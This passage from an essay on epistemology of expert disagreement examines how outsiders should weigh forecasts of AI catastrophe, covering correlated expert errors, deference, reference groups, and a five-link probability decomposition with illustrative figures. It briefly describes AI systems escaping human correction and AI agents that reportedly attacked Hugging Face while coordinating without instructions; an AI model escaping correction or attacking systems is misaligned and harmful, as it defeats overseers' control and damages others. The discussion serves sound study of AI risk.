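Interests can distort research a great deal. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an outsider can use conflicts of interest to choose between experts only if one side has much more at stake, and in the AI dispute both sides have money or reputations to protect.

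Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. AI forecasts can be checked in the same way, and specialists have done better than superforecasters on the speed of progress. But nobody can check a forecast that people will lose control of AI until they have lost it. Accuracy on short-term questions can't yet replace that test, because it had almost no correlation with people's long-term estimates in the 2022 tournament.

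### Why counting heads misleads

Goldman argues that an outsider can't simply count the experts who agree, though that seems easier than other ways of weighing them. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, for example, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion.

Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Her endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true, so an outsider who started at 50% should move to 67%. If an equally reliable expert reached the same view independently, the odds would double again and the outsider should move to 80%. If the second expert simply repeated whatever the first one said, the outsider should stay at 67%.

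Goldman proves that a follower who agrees with the first expert only some of the time still adds no evidence if he is just as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. If he agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, his agreement adds a little evidence, and the outsider's confidence that she is right should rise to 73%.

A similar problem affects numerical forecasts. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

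n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this analysis to Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. The table shows how many independent opinions a group is worth.

| Experts | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors correlate at ρ, a group of any size provides no more information than 1/ρ independent experts would. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.05 provide more information than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.2, so an outsider learns more from a few people with different backgrounds than from a long list of signatures.

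Experts who have never met can still make correlated errors. Broomell and Budescu found that overlap in the evidence experts use is central to how closely their judgements match. AI researchers see the same test results, and many of those who discuss catastrophe have read the same few authors, so surveying thousands of them would not correct a mistake they share.

Nobody knows the value of ρ for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because we can't measure errors without knowing outcomes. We can't infer it from agreement alone either, since experts can agree for good reason, as astronomers do about eclipses. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels whose answers could later be checked and found that agreement within a panel did not predict its performance. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical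 methods for combining judgements assume independent experts. If the experts' errors tend to go in the same direction, these methods will make the combined forecast look more certain than it is.

### Should an outsider defer at all?

In *Common sense as a prior* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead recommends believing what "a broad coalition of trustworthy people" would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would pick these people by signs that many people accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally often share our blind spots. He thinks this happens on LessWrong and among effective altruists.

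Beckstead treats the coalition's present opinion as only a starting point. Someone with an unusual view should test it by trying to convince the coalition's members, which is harder than beating them in an argument. A brilliant creationist could beat a schoolchild in a debate about evolution, but that should hardly change the child's mind. By this test, the case for concern about AI has become stronger since 2013, because it has persuaded Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several companies. It has not persuaded everyone of similar standing, and Beckstead admits that his approach works less well when people won't consider an argument carefully.

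Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), defends a stronger rule, that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any equally capable person. In his example, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges and have heard each other's reasons. An observer who knew nothing about trees would settle on 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Adam moved back towards 80% because the leaves still looked convincing, he would be counting the leaves twice, since his original 80% already took them into account.

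Lewis recommends that most outsiders give their own impressions almost no weight, because they know less than the experts. To anyone who dismisses the experts as biased or often wrong, he replies, "How are you better?" Showing that AI researchers have a poor forecasting record isn't enough unless your own is better.

When experts disagree, Lewis recommends not being very confident in any answer. That is sensible, but being unsure doesn't mean the risk is small. Averaging Yampolskiy's 99% with LeCun's near-zero estimate gives about 50%, which both would reject. An outsider who can't tell which of them is right still has a reason to prepare for the worse case.

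Yudkowsky argues against automatic deference in a book that begins with *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017). He thinks the experts' incentives determine whether an outsider can do better. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who finds a mistake can profit from it. But nobody could get rich by correcting the Bank of Japan's policy, which he thought had kept money too tight for years. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a reader's response to the book, takes its lesson to be that outsiders should judge each case separately and avoid general rules about how far to trust experts.

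The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky was siding with economists who had already criticised the bank, so he had to choose between experts, as Goldman's listener does. His point about incentives still applies to AI. In 2009 a computer scientist had little to gain from examining the case for concern, so the profession's scepticism deserved less weight than its usual judgements. But people who forecast catastrophe lose nothing if they are wrong about 2100, which weakens their authority too.

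Part of the dispute goes away if people keep two estimates. Lewis separates the estimate you reach from your own reading of the evidence from the one you reach after taking other people's views into account. He advises people to publish the first, so that others can combine the estimates without counting any of them twice.

A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations of people who guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. With two people, for example, if the second gives half the weight to the first person's guess, their average is only as accurate as 1.6 independent guesses, because the first person's observation counts in both. AI surveys could avoid this loss by asking researchers for two estimates, one based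 only on their own evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account.

### Which experts count?

An outsider who decides to defer to experts still has to choose which group. In *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, asked whether experts shared his view that general AI would most likely turn out extremely badly. The most cited AI authors seemed less pessimistic, but he thought most of them had given little thought to long-term effects, though they knew current methods well.

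The people who had thought about those effects were no better as a reference group. Muehlhauser called them, and himself, "scholastic experts" because they knew the arguments but had no special record of accurate predictions. Some may have chosen the subject because they already believed in it. He compared them with specialists in arguments about God's existence, most of whom believed in God before they learned the arguments. When no group is clearly trustworthy, he stops trying to decide whether his view is contrarian, combines several ways of estimating the answer and stays very uncertain.

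His readers disagreed about the comparison with religion. One used it to argue for keeping the wider community of AI researchers in the group. Another replied that parents teach children to believe in God but not to fear AI, so people must encounter some argument before they worry. A third said that watching *The Terminator* was enough to make people worry.

Another reader thought Muehlhauser should also have counted experts on humanity's long-term future, because the claim that AI is dangerous is partly about that future and conflicts with what many other intelligent people expect. Similarly, someone who wanted to find out whether the Bible describes God correctly would consult experts on religion in general as well as experts on the Bible. The reader admitted that it isn't clear who these experts on the future are, but suggested that superforecasters might be the best candidates. Larsen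 would object that superforecasters know too little about AI.

Expertise from other fields is relevant to the later steps in the argument about risk, such as how societies respond to upheaval. A historian can help to judge that, but has no special insight into whether a model can design a good experiment.

The economist Tyler Cowen proposed national security specialists as another group of experts in a 2023 column, which he excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* They deal with serious dangers all the time, and he had not seen many of them resign to warn about AI. This is weak evidence, because they may not have examined the argument, just as many computer scientists had not. Cowen's more important point is that people judge AI risk mainly by their prior assumptions. He assumes that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence is not the dominant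 factor in human affairs. Many people who worry about AI assume that societies are fragile and that AI systems could easily coordinate.

Cowen then asks who the experts on these assumptions are. No single group is expert on all of them, but specialists can study some of them separately. Historians can examine how well societies have withstood earlier shocks. Security researchers can test whether AI systems coordinate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without instructions. That incident counts against the view that coordination is hard for AI, but it doesn't show whether societies are robust.

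*Ingroup deference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a partial correction for selection. If a community's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start, its members should shift their views some way towards those of outsiders. How far depends on whether the founders had better evidence or just an unusual temperament.

### Multiplying the five links

An outsider can divide the question between fields, so that no one group has to answer all of it. They can ask the relevant specialists how likely each of the five links is, given the earlier ones, and multiply the answers. No field has published a full set of such estimates, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the method. The low and high figures show disagreement within each field, and the last column shows how the product changes when one link moves from low to high and the others stay in the middle.

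| Link | Whom to ask | Low | Middle | High | Total if only this link changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | Machine-learning researchers | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| The gains accelerate progress | Economists of innovation | 10% | 40% | 70% | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| The systems' aims conflict with ours | Machine-learning researchers and decision theorists | 10% | 40% | 80% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
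| People cannot correct them in time | Computer security specialists | 5% | 30% | 70% | 0.2% to 2.7% |
| The outcome is catastrophic | Specialists in biosecurity and risk | 5% | 30% | 70% | 0.2% to 2.7% |

The middle figures give

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0115, or about 1.2%.

The high figures give 26%, and the low ones about 1 in 67,000. Every estimate for a single link in this example is between 5% and 95%, but the totals can differ by a factor of about 17,000.

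In this example, the most testable link, that AI can do AI research, has the least effect on the total, and the last two links have the most. This ranking depends on the width of the invented ranges. If machine-learning researchers' estimates for the first link ranged from 5% to 95%, that link would affect the total more than any other.

An outsider using this method still has to choose which experts to ask. Biologists, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers all claim some expertise on the aims of AI systems. Asking only people at the low end of that row would give a total one-eighth as large as asking only people at the high end.

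A more serious weakness is that specialists may not assume that the earlier links hold when they estimate a later one. Suppose society is equally likely to be fragile, with a 55% chance of failure at each of the last two links, or robust, with a 5% chance at each. The average for each link is 30%, as in the table. But if people have already failed to correct the systems, society is probably fragile, so the chance of catastrophe at the last link is about 51%. Using 51% instead of 30% for that link raises the total from 1.2% to 2.0%.

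The statistician Nate Silver made a mistake of this kind in August 2015, when he listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which gave an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprise can't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the later ones should rise. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He also warns that people rarely give any step a probability close to 100%, so anyone can make a conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into more steps. For example, ten steps at 80% each give the conclusion a probability of only 11%.

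The multiplication leaves out other routes to catastrophe as well. AI systems could develop harmful aims and escape control without any acceleration. If the middle figures stay the same, but slower progress cuts the chance of failing to correct the systems from 30% to 10%, that route adds

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0058, or about 0.6%,

and raises the total by half. People who deliberately use obedient AI to cause harm would add more, and an outsider would have to ask a different set of experts how much.
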